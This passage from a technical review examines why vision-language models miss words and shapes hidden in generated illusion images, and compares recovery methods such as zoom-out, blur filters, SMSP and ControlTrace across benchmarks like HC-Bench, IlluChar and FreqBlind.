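Clean images pose a bigger problem for this explanation. A black character on a white canvas leaves most patches blank, and blank patches presumably produce very similar vectors, yet the models read 87.5 to 97.7% of IlluChar's clean images. A longer input doesn't necessarily hurt either. Tu and colleagues' method, SMSP, adds filtered copies to the original picture, which raises Qwen3-VL-8B's input from 1,023 to 2,949 tokens and still improves its reading.

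A model can also miss the text when it has few tokens. When Chen and Soydaner shrank the HC-Bench pictures to 64 pixels along the longer side, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 2.7%, compared with 17.0% on the originals. A model that small may handle tiny pictures poorly, and accidental matches had probably inflated its score on the originals. The explanation may still hold in a narrower form, in which many *background* tokens make it harder for the language model to find the few that matter.

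### Encoders trained on captions

Qu and colleagues looked for the hidden message in the vector CLIP produces as its final description of a picture. They plotted the vectors of their illusion images on a two-dimensional map that places similar pictures close together. Pictures generated from the same scene prompt formed clusters, whatever message they contained. The vectors were also closer to those of the scene descriptions than to those of the hidden messages. Maps linking words to image patches gave a similar result. For *truck* or *red bricks*, CLIP highlighted the right part of a ruined street, but for the symbol hidden in the same picture, it highlighted the wrong areas.

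CLIP's training offers a plausible reason. The encoder learned from 400 million pictures and their captions by matching each picture with its own caption among many others. In a standard form of this objective, the loss for picture i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ]

where vᵢ is the picture's vector, tᵢ is the vector of its caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when the picture's vector moves closer to its own caption than to the others. A word in the image that no caption mentions does not help with this, so the encoder has little reason to represent it. Most captions describe the most obvious content, and CLIP's pictures date from before 2021, when generated illusion images were not yet common. Qu and colleagues also blame CLIP's single, fixed look at each picture.

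The clusters show that the scene dominates CLIP's description, but a weaker trace of the word could still be present. Competition from the scene also can't fully explain why models miss the word, because no model read more than 3.1% of the large characters in IlluChar's stripes and dots, which contain no objects for a caption to mention.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* uses images with no scene, only a sharp text and a soft text overlaid. On its 300 images at 512 by 512 pixels, six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read 80 to 99.7% of the sharp texts but at most 1% of the soft ones. People read the soft text in 96.3% of the images. A prompt that explained both layers and told the models to ignore the outlines did not help. Since both layers are text, a preference for objects over words cannot explain the failures. Training may still play a part, because most lettering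 in photographs has sharp edges, and an encoder may learn to rely on them. The study did not test the soft text alone, so it cannot show whether the outlines interfere with it or the models read soft letters poorly even without them.

### What the encoder keeps

When a model replies "no text", its vision encoder may have lost the word or kept it in a form that the language model does not use. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* uses probes to test which happens. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors while the model stays unchanged. The researchers generated 500 pairs of scenes with and without hidden text and gave the probes the average of all patch vectors from Qwen3.5-9B's encoder.

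At five depths in the encoder, the probes detected the presence of text with an AUC of 0.956 to 0.981. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes were much worse at identifying which character was there. Their best AUC was 0.718 with ten possible Chinese characters and 0.612 with ten Latin letters.

So the encoder registers that these pictures are different, but the AUC for presence may overstate how much of the text it detects. The pictures without text were made from an all-black control image, which may have darkened the whole scene, and a probe could pick up that difference in brightness. The identity scores probably understate how much the encoder captures, because averaging the patches discards most of the arrangement of strokes that makes up a letter.

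Using only the patches under the strokes raised the AUC to 0.774 at the middle depth, compared with 0.684 for the same number of random patches from the area around the text. When the researchers moved the stroke-shaped selection to a different position, the AUC fell to 0.649. Using patches from the right place therefore makes the character easier to identify, as an attention explanation would predict. But the exact selection also carries information about the letter's shape, and even with that advantage the probe was still far from perfect.

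Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the encoder needs to change. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of reasoning in VLMs, reports that training on difficult perception tasks stalled early when the vision part stayed fixed, but succeeded when it could change. Both kinds of training worked on conventional visual question answering. Qu and colleagues trained classifiers on CLIP to separate hateful illusion images from harmless ones. Their best classifier reached 63.7% accuracy with CLIP fixed and 93.8% when all of CLIP could change. The test pictures probably shared many hidden messages with the training pictures, so the higher accuracy may partly reflect memorised shapes.

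Retraining CLIP helped even though it changed neither the texture in the pictures nor the encoder's basic design, so the failure is at least partly learned. Texture could still be the immediate obstacle, since an encoder can learn either to depend on texture or to ignore it.

### Which experiment would separate the explanations?

Shrinking a picture simultaneously removes fine texture, reduces the number of tokens and brings distant strokes closer together. A useful experiment has to change these one at a time. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* comes closest to this in a test of Qwen3.5-9B on SquintBench. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for nearly correct text.

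| Image tokens | No extra filtering | Low-pass filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Original number (median 400) | 26.4 | 39.3 |
| 64 | 29.2 | 67.0, with a stronger filter |

Filtering helped even when the number of tokens stayed the same. This supports interference from texture and counts against a simple version of the redundancy explanation, because blurring makes neighbouring patches more alike. Cutting the number of tokens without extra filtering added less than three points, and changing contrast alone also helped much less than filtering. However, the filters in the two rows differ in strength, and creating the 64-token pictures had already removed some fine detail, so the jump from 39.3 to 67.0 could come from the stronger filter, the shorter input or both.

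A cleaner test would apply the same filters at every token count and reduce the count without shrinking the picture. Li and colleagues propose trimming redundant vectors after the encoder has processed the full-size image, which could make this test possible. Trimming should restore reading, even with all the texture still there, if redundancy is the main problem, but it should help little if texture has already damaged the encoder's description of the letters.

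Testing for high-frequency attention bias requires an open model and an unaltered picture. Researchers could stop the background patches from influencing the other patches inside the encoder, then compare the result with blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches. If the model read the word much better only when the background was blocked, that would be direct evidence of the bias. The boundary of the blocked area should be a plain rectangle around the word, because a mask that followed the letters would reveal the word.

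Researchers could test the role of captions by training two copies of an encoder on the same illusion images. One copy's captions would describe only the scene, while the other's would also include the hidden word. Both copies would see the same textures and produce the same number of tokens. If only the second copy learned to read new words in new scenes, the difference in captions would be the reason.

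## Does shrinking or blurring the image let a model read the word?

People find a hidden word by stepping back or squinting, and software can get a similar effect by shrinking or blurring the picture before it reaches the model. This usually helps, but how much depends on the strength of the filter relative to the size of the letters. Shrinking, the simplest method, has produced results from 2.7% to 100% on HC-Bench, the small set of hidden words and objects described earlier.

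### Zoom-out

Li and colleagues proposed zoom-out, a method that requires no training and works with any VLM. It shrinks the picture to between 32 and 128 pixels across, keeping its proportions, and sends the small copy to the model with the original question. A copy 64 pixels wide can carry at most 32 light-dark cycles across its width. At about three cycles per letter, that is enough to show a ten-letter word but too few to show fine detail such as leaves or brickwork.

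The same eleven models that had failed on the full-size pictures did far better on the small ones.

| Model | Hidden text after zoom-out (%) | Hidden objects after zoom-out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 | 96.43 |
| Grok 3 | 98.21 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.21 | 100 |
| Mistral | 96.43 | 100 |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro | 96.43 | 98.21 |
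| Kimi-VL-A3B | 94.64 | 91.07 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 92.86 | 94.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.07 | 98.21 |

The abstract reports an accuracy of over 99%, but only five of the eleven models reached that level across text and objects. Together, the models got 1,202 of 1,232 answers right, or 97.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the errors to thin strokes in Chinese characters, which merge when the picture shrinks, and to rare objects such as Cologne Cathedral, which have no distinctive outline at that size.

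The range of 32 to 128 pixels comes from a test on a single picture, which hides the words *New York*. All five models tested read it within this range, and none read it at larger sizes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two Qwen2-VL models also read it somewhere between 8 and 32 pixels, presumably near 32, since a picture 8 pixels wide has room for only four cycles of light and dark. One picture is not enough to tell which sizes work for longer or shorter words.

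The team also tried to imitate squinting by changing brightness and contrast, but almost every attempt failed. They darkened the same picture by 32, 64 or 128 levels and raised its contrast by 32 or 64. Another version combined edge detection, colour segmentation and histogram equalization, which spreads the picture's brightness values more evenly over the available range.

The Fourier transform explains why simple brightness and contrast changes do so little. Suppose that software replaces each pixel value I with aI + b, where a sets the contrast and b the brightness. Unless pixels reach pure black or white, every wave in the picture except the constant background then becomes

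F′(u, v) = a · F(u, v)

Resizing the image scales the word and the texture by the same factor, so the texture hides the word as much as before. Blurring the image weakens the texture more than the word.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in larger samples of 300 to 1,000 pictures with faintly hidden object shapes from their FreqBlind set. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 1.1% of the shapes in unprocessed pictures. It named between 1.3% and 2.0% after adjustments that change only brightness, contrast or colour, such as contrast stretching, histogram equalization or conversion to pure black and white. Edge detection and sharpening did no better.

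### Do the zoom-out scores include hinted answers?

It is unclear whether the models read the small pictures without a hint. Li and colleagues write that they gave the model the small picture with the original prompt, and that they wanted the method to work without additional prompts. But in describing the experiments, they also write that models that failed the direct question received the follow-up hint, which named the correct answer. In some of the successes, the model may therefore have only agreed with the hint.

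The reported improvements also do not settle whether the zoom-out scores include hinted answers. Each improvement is a model's score with zoom-out minus its best score without it, and that best score could include hinted answers. Grok 3's gain on objects, for instance, is 91.07 points, which is 100% minus the 8.93% it scored with hints. The comparison would be consistent if the zoom-out scores also included hinted answers, but this does not prove that they did.

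Hints helped little on full-size pictures, but models might agree with a hint more readily when the picture is tiny and blurred, because there is less detail to contradict it.

It is also unclear how the team picked a size for each image, because the paper gives only a range. If they tried several sizes and counted an image as read when any of them produced the right answer, the result would be an any-view score. That score would be higher than the accuracy at any single size, unless one size worked for every image that could be read at some size.

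### Two re-tests on HC-Bench

Two other teams tried zoom-out on the same benchmark and got much lower scores.

In Chen and Soydaner's test, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 17.0% to 2.7% on 64-pixel copies. The entire drop came from hidden objects, where it went from 16 correct answers to none. On text, it got three of 56 right both times. The accidental matches with the surface scene probably disappeared because the scene was harder to describe at that size.

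Chen and Soydaner suggest that such a small picture leaves too little visual information for a small model. Qwen3-VL uses roughly one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, and if Qwen2-VL is similar, a 64-pixel picture becomes only about four tokens. But the larger Qwen2-VL-7B would have nearly the same limit, and Li and colleagues report that it read all 56 texts at sizes of 32 to 128 pixels.

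Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 56 pictures with hidden objects and the 28 with Latin text, without giving hints. They showed each picture at five widths and asked two questions at each width. One, taken from the original study, was whether any text was hidden in the image. For the other, they told the model that the arrangement of things in the scene formed a hidden word and asked what the word was.

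| Width given to the model | Text, original question (%) | Text, direct request for the word (%) | Objects, original question (%) | Objects, direct request for the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 28.6 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 40 pixels | 35.7 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| 64 pixels | 50.0 | 50.0 | 28.6 | 21.4 |
| 85 pixels | 57.1 | 53.6 | 26.8 | 25.0 |
| 128 pixels | 46.4 | 50.0 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

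With the original question, the model read one of the 28 words (3.6%) in the unprocessed pictures. Zooming out raised this to as many as 16 of 28 (57%), still far below the 91 to 100% in the original study. The three tests differ in several ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Chen and Soydaner | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | eleven models, including Qwen2-VL-7B and 72B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
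| Pictures | all 112 | all 112 | 84, with Latin text only |
| Size | 32 to 128 pixels | 64 pixels on the longer side | five fixed widths |
| Hints | unclear | original prompts | none |
| Scoring | by hand; exact words, general category for objects | original rules | automatic; word may appear within a longer answer |
| Text read | 91 to 100% | 5.4% | 25 to 57% |

These differences rule out a single explanation, but some are more plausible causes than others. The automatic scoring probably lowered the object scores in the re-test by Liu and colleagues, because 14 of the 56 objects have proper names or non-English labels. For Cologne Cathedral, the answer "a church" would satisfy the original rule but could fail the automatic one. For text, the automatic rule is fairly lenient, and leaving out Chinese characters removed one known source of errors. It also seems unlikely that Qwen2.5-VL-7B is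 so much worse at reading than the older Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 100% in the original study. Hints and the choice of size for each picture therefore more likely explain the gap in text scores, though neither team tested them separately.

Zoom-out did better on some of the pictures in FreqBlind, which hides four-letter words at three conditioning strengths. Given copies shrunk to 40 pixels wide, Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 9.1% of the words at a strength of 1.0 (up from 0.1% on the unprocessed pictures), 68.8% at 1.5 (up from 0.7%) and 82.9% at 2.0 (up from 6.9%). Object shapes were harder, with 37.4% correct after zoom-out even at the highest strength.

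Familiar spelling probably helps the model read words after zoom-out. When Liu and colleagues replaced 25 real words with anagrams, keeping the same letters and typeface, accuracy after zoom-out fell by 34.8 points. Rearranging the letters also changes the pattern of light and dark, so spelling may not explain the whole drop, but the model seems to use its knowledge of the language to complete partly legible words.

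Zoom-out also makes answers faster. On one graphics processor, an answer took 83.5 milliseconds with a 40-pixel copy and 138.6 milliseconds with the full picture. However, even when the prompt allowed the answer "none", Qwen2.5-VL-7B falsely reported a hidden animal or object in 10.5% of 10,000 ordinary photographs after zoom-out. It may often have named something plainly visible, and the prompt encouraged this by stating that the picture contained a hidden pattern. With the same prompt, it correctly named only 0.7% of the faintest hidden shapes.

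### Fixed blur filters

Blurring removes fine detail without making the picture smaller. Rostamkhani and colleagues designed a filter for their *Illusory VQA* pictures that imitates half-closed eyes:

1. A Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours in a window of 61 by 61 pixels, giving more weight to nearby ones.
2. A second blur takes the plain average over 20 by 20 pixels.
3. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a window of 5 by 5 pixels.
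4. The software converts the picture to grey and lightly sharpens it.

The filter helped GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision considerably when they only had to choose from a list of possible answers.

| Model | Hidden digits, before → after (%) | Hidden clothes, before → after (%) | Hidden animals, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.47 → 67.97 | 16.67 → 48.73 | 34.89 → 83.99 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 21.82 → 63.82 | 11.05 → 40.57 | 25.27 → 85.73 |
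| BLIP-2 | 15.67 → 40.20 | 11.69 → 45.15 | 32.64 → 93.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.02 → 9.02 | 9.00 → 13.73 | 13.91 → 51.18 |

BLIP-2, an older open model, scored slightly above the 93.03% that people had reached on unfiltered animals. The filter helped much less with strings of three to five characters, where GPT-4o's word error rate fell from 90.26% to 76.40% and Gemini's from 90.48% to 82.73%. GPT-4o also misread some filtered pictures that it had read correctly without the filter.

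The filter may be too strong for many of these strings. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels halves the amplitude of waves at

k½ ≈ 0.187 · W / σ

cycles per image, where W is the picture's width in pixels. The two blurs together act roughly like one Gaussian with a σ of 11 pixels. On a picture 512 pixels wide, that puts the half-amplitude cut-off at about 9 cycles. At three cycles per letter, a string that fills the picture's width needs about 9 cycles for three characters and 15 for five. The filter therefore weakens the longer strings along with the texture.

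The same filter is only about half as strong on a picture 1,000 pixels wide, where the cut-off rises to about 17 cycles. Tu and colleagues tested it on their 1,000-pixel IlluChar pictures. They also tested a filter that blurs the picture and then applies histogram equalization, taken from Qu and colleagues' study of hateful illusions. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B depended heavily on the size of the characters.

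| Version given to Qwen3-VL-8B | Scenes: large / medium / small (%) | Textures: large / medium / small (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 2.4 / 6.4 / 6.7 | 0.6 / 11.4 / 48.7 |
| Blur and sharpen | 26.0 / 81.9 / 80.0 | 20.9 / 59.1 / 17.1 |
| Blur with histogram equalization | 41.8 / 42.9 / 6.7 | 42.6 / 66.0 / 1.4 |

Blur with histogram equalization worked better on large characters but destroyed most of the small ones. Even on clean black-on-white images, it reduced the model's accuracy on small characters from 97.1% to 10.0%. The milder filter kept small characters legible in scenes but not in textures.

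Replacing every picture with a filtered copy would also make a model less accurate on ordinary images. Tu and colleagues found that blurring and sharpening the images lowered accuracy from 47.5% to 14.5% on SimpleVQA, a set of factual questions about pictures, and from 70.0% to 45.5% on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday scenes. Blurring with histogram equalization was no better on either test. A system that uses a fixed filter would therefore have to also keep the original picture, or identify in advance which pictures might contain hidden text.

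### A middle setting works best

Liu and colleagues applied one filter at a time, at different strengths, to FreqBlind's faintest object shapes, which were made at a conditioning strength of 1.0. The images are 512 pixels wide, so the formula above converts each Gaussian blur into a cut-off in cycles.

| Standard deviation of the blur | Approximate cut-off (cycles per image) | Hidden shapes named (%) |
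|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 24 | 2.3 |
| 8 pixels | 12 | 11.0 |
| 16 pixels | 6 | 15.0 |
| 24 pixels | 4 | 5.3 |
| 32 pixels | 3 | 2.1 |
| 48 pixels | 2 | 2.1 |

A weak blur leaves too much texture, and a strong one removes the shape as well. The 95% intervals for 8 and 16 pixels overlap (7.4 to 15.0% and 9.8 to 20.6%), so it is unclear which is better. Accuracy with sharp low-pass filters was also higher at 25 cycles (8.7%) than at 50 or 100.

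Shrinking had a similar effect on these faint shapes. Copies 16 or 32 pixels wide gave about 6%, while those 64, 85 and 128 pixels wide gave between 1.0% and 1.4%, hardly better than the original. HC-Bench text instead gave better results at 64 to 128 pixels than at 32. Its words are more strongly conditioned, so they can tolerate more of the texture, and some are long, so they need more pixels.

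The amount of blur also matters more for words than for shapes. Across all three conditioning strengths, Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 59.8% of FreqBlind's words after an 8-pixel blur but only 39.2% after a 16-pixel blur, while its shape scores barely changed (34.8% and 34.3%). At three cycles per letter, a four-letter word that spans 86% of the picture needs about 14 cycles per image. The 8-pixel blur cuts off near 12 cycles, while the 16-pixel blur cuts off near 6 and removes much of what distinguishes the letters.

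When Liu and colleagues added histogram equalization after the 8-pixel blur, accuracy fell to 56.3% on words and 29.5% on shapes. Most of the benefit of a blur-and-equalize filter therefore seems to come from the blur.

### Matching the filter to the letters

The right cut-off can be estimated from the size of the letters. If a letter needs about three cycles of light and dark across its width, and it is w pixels wide in a picture of W pixels, the filter should keep frequencies up to about

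k = 3 · W / w

cycles per image. Consider three pieces of text in a picture 1,000 pixels wide, with letter sizes that fit IlluChar's large, medium and small groups.

| Hidden text | Width of each character | Calculation | Estimated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large character | 600 pixels | 3 × 1,000 / 600 | 5 cycles |
| A three-letter word, such as *you* | 250 pixels | 3 × 1,000 / 250 | 12 cycles |
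| An eight-digit string, such as 24681357 | 120 pixels | 3 × 1,000 / 120 | 25 cycles |

Tu and colleagues arrived at nearly the same values by testing instead. They tried settings on the largest and smallest characters, kept the best for each, and placed a third between them. On a 1,000-pixel picture, their settings correspond to cut-offs of 6, 12 and 25 cycles. The calculation in the table is not theirs. It assumes that Solomon and Pelli's three-cycle figure for human readers can serve as a minimum for VLMs, but that figure is not a measured minimum for legibility and may not apply to VLMs.

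Still, the estimate agrees with a test in which Qwen3-VL-8B received the original picture and one filtered copy.

| Cut-off of the filtered copy | Large characters (%) | Medium characters (%) | Small characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cycles | 76.1 | 65.4 | 47.0 |
| 12 cycles | 54.3 | 90.5 | 74.7 |
| 25 cycles | 15.1 | 87.2 | 88.0 |

Each cut-off gave the best result for the character size it should suit, although 12 and 25 cycles were almost equally good for medium characters. The model read about 45% of small characters without any filtered copy, mostly in textures, so it could have read nearly all of the 47.0% it got at 6 cycles from the original image. The 47.0% therefore doesn't show that small characters survived the filter.

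Tu and colleagues also shrank each filtered copy to 100, 200 or 400 pixels and placed it on a white canvas, so this test doesn't measure the effect of the filter alone. When they used all three copies but left out the filtering, accuracy on large characters fell from 77.2% to 31.8%. When they left out the shrinking instead, it fell to 42.8%. Both steps therefore helped, even though each removes fine detail.

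Three cycles are probably too few for IlluChar's more complex Chinese characters, which can have several parallel strokes. Keeping six horizontal strokes apart takes about six cycles from the top of the character to the bottom. If the character is 600 pixels high, that is 10 cycles per image, which a cut-off of 6 would remove. A milder filter would preserve the strokes but also let through more of the background, so the best cut-off depends on the character's complexity as well as its size.

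## Can a system recover the hidden text without being told how to look?

The right filter reveals most hidden words, but which filter is right depends on how large and intricate the characters are, and a system that has not yet read the word lacks this information. It can instead try several filters at once or use a network trained to redraw the hidden pattern. Researchers have also trained VLMs to read the unprocessed picture, and some VLMs can now edit images themselves.

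### SMSP: three filters and the original

Tu and colleagues designed SMSP, short for Strategy of Multi-Scale Perception, to work with any VLM and without training. It treats every picture in the same way:

1. Software low-pass filters an H by W picture, removing every wave above λ · min(H, W)/2 cycles per image. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much detail survives.
2. It shrinks the filtered picture by a factor s and pastes it into the middle of a white canvas of the original size.
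3. It repeats these steps with two other pairs of λ and s.
4. The VLM receives the original and the three copies in one request. The prompt explains that all four show the same image and contain the same hidden character or word. The model gives one answer.

The settings form a geometric progression. With K copies, copy i uses

λᵢ = λ₁ · (λ_K / λ₁)^((i−1)/(K−1))

and the same rule gives sᵢ. The strongest filter has λ₁ = 0.012 and s₁ = 0.1, and the weakest has λ₃ = 0.05 and s₃ = 0.4. The middle copy therefore has λ₂ = √(0.012 × 0.05) ≈ 0.024 and s₂ = 0.2. Each copy is twice as wide as the one before and keeps about twice as many cycles, which suits characters half the size.

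Qwen3-VL-8B read far fewer large characters when the team left out the shrinking step. Shrinking does not remove any more detail, because the filter has already removed everything above 6 cycles and even the smallest copy of a 1,000-pixel picture, at 100 pixels wide, can carry 50. It must help in some other way, perhaps by reducing the distances between strokes. A character 600 pixels wide becomes 60 pixels wide and spans about two of the model's image tokens instead of 19. The white margin may also help.

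All six models improved on IlluChar.

| Model | Generated scenes, before → after (%) | Noise textures, before → after (%) | Clean images, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.8 → 77.2 | 16.7 → 87.3 | 93.2 → 97.3 |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.9 → 69.8 | 28.5 → 83.5 | 95.3 → 98.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.4 → 82.4 | 20.0 → 88.6 | 97.7 → 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 → 50.2 | 9.3 → 62.9 | 89.1 → 93.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2 → 56.6 | 25.8 → 73.8 | 94.9 → 95.9 |
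| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 → 41.9 | 1.2 → 58.6 | 87.5 → 93.4 |

Across all illusion images, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 13.0% to 84.0%. People read 99% of the scenes, and large characters account for much of the remaining gap. With SMSP, GPT-5.2 read 72.3% of medium-sized characters in scenes but only 38.4% of large ones, probably in part because the strongest filter merges strokes in complex Chinese characters.

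A single filter sometimes beats SMSP. On small characters in scenes, GPT-5.2 scored 85.3% with the blur-and-sharpen filter and 77.3% with SMSP, a difference of six pictures out of 75. SMSP's main advantage is that it works across all sizes, while each single filter fails badly on at least one size.

It also works on other hidden content. On the *Illusory VQA* pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 34.0% to 97.5% on animals, 22.0% to 88.0% on digits, and 8.5% to 51.5% on clothes.

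The extra copies make answers somewhat slower. Qwen3-VL-8B took 1.08 seconds to answer with the original alone, 1.43 seconds with three copies, and 2.07 seconds with six. Using six copies instead of three nearly doubled the input again, but accuracy improved little beyond four.

Including the original picture protects the model's performance on ordinary questions. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy went from 47.5% to 46.5% on SimpleVQA, 70.0% to 71.0% on RealWorldQA, and 71.0% to 68.0% on MMStar, another set of questions about pictures. Without the original, the three scores fell to 5.0%, 44.0% and 25.5%.

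SMSP does not require the size of the hidden characters, but it works better when the prompt states that they exist. The prompt for IlluChar stated that the picture contained a hidden number, letter or other character. When Liu and colleagues tried SMSP on the 28 HC-Bench pictures with Latin text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 42.9% of them after a prompt that asserted a hidden word, but only 10.7% when asked what the image contained and whether any text was hidden in it. The change of wording hardly affected zoom-out.

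### ControlTrace: redrawing the hidden pattern

Filtering leaves a blurred version of the scene, in which the word may still be faint. ControlTrace, which Liu and colleagues presented in September 2026, instead tries to recover the control image that guided the generator. A small network estimates that image, and a VLM then reads the result.

The network is a U-Net, a common design for turning one picture into another. It shrinks the illusion image to 256 by 256 pixels, then halves the resolution four times to reach a grid of 16 by 16 cells. Each cell summarises a large part of the picture, which helps the network find broad shapes. The second half enlarges the grid step by step, using direct links from the first half for the detail needed to place the edges. The network has 8.4 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the VLM that reads its drawings.

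The team trained the network on 12,000 pairs, each consisting of an illusion image and its control image. They took 2,000 control images from FIGR-8, a collection of icons, and generated six scenes around each one, all at a conditioning strength of 1.0. Because the same icon appeared in different scenes, the network could reduce its errors only by ignoring the scenery and drawing the icon.

Let c be the true control image, ĝ the network's drawing and N the number of pixels. The training loss has three parts:

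L = L_rec + 0.25 · L_grad + 0.5 · L_edge

The reconstruction loss compares the two pictures directly:

L_rec = (1/N) Σᵢ |ĝᵢ − cᵢ| + 1 − (ĝ · c) / (|ĝ| |c|)

Its first term is the average error in brightness. The second term is one minus the cosine similarity of the two pictures, so it falls as their overall patterns become more similar.

The gradient loss compares how sharply brightness changes at each point. If E(x) is the strength of the edges in picture x, then

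L_grad = (1/N) Σᵢ |E(ĝ)ᵢ − E(c)ᵢ|

The edge loss trains a second output of the network, which estimates the probability pᵢ that pixel i lies on an edge of the control image. The label bᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not:

L_edge = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ bᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − bᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

The system discards this second output after training, and it mattered little. Accuracy on faint shapes fell by 0.27 points without the edge loss and by 2.20 points without the gradient loss.

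The choice of target mattered far more. When the same network learned to reproduce a more strongly conditioned version of the scene instead of the control image, a VLM named only 13.3% of the faint shapes, compared with 45.4% for the normal version. The gain therefore depends on the network learning to draw the plain pattern.

### Results on FreqBlind

The team built FreqBlind to compare recovery methods at different conditioning strengths. It contains 50 object shapes, which the paper calls contours, and 50 four-letter words, half real and half invented but pronounceable. Each target appears in 20 scenes at three strengths, for 6,000 images in total. None of the control images or scene prompts appeared in ControlTrace's training data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave all the answers without a list of options.

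| Method | Words at 1.0 / 1.5 / 2.0 (%) | Words, all (%) | Shapes at 1.0 / 1.5 / 2.0 (%) | Shapes, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed picture | 0.1 / 0.7 / 6.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 / 5.5 / 12.3 | 6.3 |
| Zoom-out to 40 pixels | 9.1 / 68.8 / 82.9 | 53.6 | 2.8 / 18.1 / 37.4 | 19.4 |
| SMSP | 17.6 / 80.2 / 92.3 | 63.4 | 12.7 / 40.1 / 47.2 | 33.3 |
| ControlTrace | 28.3 / 75.1 / 81.5 | 61.6 | 45.4 / 65.6 / 69.6 | 60.2 |

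ControlTrace is clearly better on shapes, especially faint ones. SMSP is slightly ahead on words overall, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. ControlTrace does better on the faintest words, and SMSP does better on the clearer ones.

The VLM's reading ability limits ControlTrace on clear words. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B received the true control images for a sample of the pictures, it read only 80.0% of the words, so even perfect drawings would have left ControlTrace near its score of 81.5% at the highest strength. SMSP may avoid this limit by showing the word at several smaller sizes. InternVL3-8B, however, read 94.0% of the true control images but only 80.3% of ControlTrace's drawings at the highest strength, so the drawings also lose some information. Training on icons instead of lettering may have contributed to this loss.

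On faint shapes, ControlTrace beat SMSP by 15.0 to 39.3 points with each of four VLMs reading the results. The comparison favours ControlTrace a little, because its team used FreqBlind scores to choose among versions of the network, while SMSP kept the settings from its original study.

Liu and colleagues report no human scores for FreqBlind. Some pictures made at a strength of 1.0 may be illegible to people, so ControlTrace could be reading patterns that an ordinary viewer would miss.

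ControlTrace is also fast. A complete answer took 146.0 milliseconds with ControlTrace, compared with 138.6 with the unprocessed picture and 373.8 with SMSP. The VLM still receives only one picture, so its input does not grow.

### Why any-view scoring flatters a method

Chen and Soydaner reported an even higher score than Tu and colleagues with a much smaller model. They asked Qwen2-VL-2B separately about seven versions of each HC-Bench picture: the original, a copy with more contrast, an edge map, a blurred copy, and three versions that separate a foreground from a background. The model scored 98.2%, compared with 17.0% on the originals.

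This is an any-view score, so one correct answer out of seven was enough. If each answer had an independent chance p of being right, the chance of at least one success would be

P = 1 − (1 − p)⁷

A model that was right 20% of the time on each of the seven versions would score 79% if its answers were independent. In practice they are not, so the gain is smaller. Adding versions can raise the score but never lower it, because wrong answers don't count against the method.

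Repeated attempts also raise the chance of an accidental match with the surface scene. Seven independent attempts at the model's 28.6% on unprocessed objects would give about 91%, so the reported 100% on objects is weak evidence that the model found them. The 96.4% on text is more convincing, because seven independent attempts at the original rate of 5.4% would give only 32%. Some of the versions must therefore have made the words legible.

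A working system has to choose one answer without knowing which is correct. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking the most common of the seven answers and breaking ties in favor of the answer from the earliest version in the list. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 3.6% of the Latin texts and 3.6% of the objects in HC-Bench right when asked the original question. When asked directly for the hidden content, it got 21.4% of the texts and 8.9% of the objects right.

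Besides its different scoring, the re-test used a different VLM, 84 of the 112 pictures, and filter settings that the team had to choose because the original paper did not give them. FreqBlind allows a cleaner comparison because the same seven answers can be scored both ways.

| Score on FreqBlind | Words (%) | Shapes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of seven answers correct | 43.0 | 45.1 |
| Most common answer correct | 23.0 | 19.4 |

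Any-view scoring roughly doubled the result. A better way of choosing among the versions' answers might recover part of that difference, because voting works badly when most versions still show the scene. In 58.8% of the shape tests, voting gave the same answer as the unprocessed picture. Chen and Soydaner's moderation system learns which versions to rely on, but it matches pictures to a list of known messages and does not apply to open questions like these.

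### False alarms

Recovery is useful only if the system reports nothing when nothing is hidden. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave all the methods the prompt from their zoom-out test, which allowed the answer "none", and ran them on FreqBlind's faintest shapes and on four kinds of pictures with no hidden content.

| Pictures | Zoom-out (%) | SMSP (%) | Seven views, most common answer (%) | ControlTrace (%) |
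|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden shape: any content reported | 3.5 | 9.6 | 0.1 | 61.5 |
| Hidden shape: correct shape named | 0.7 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 36.3 |
| Ordinary photographs: false alarm | 10.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Generated scenes, no control image: false alarm | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
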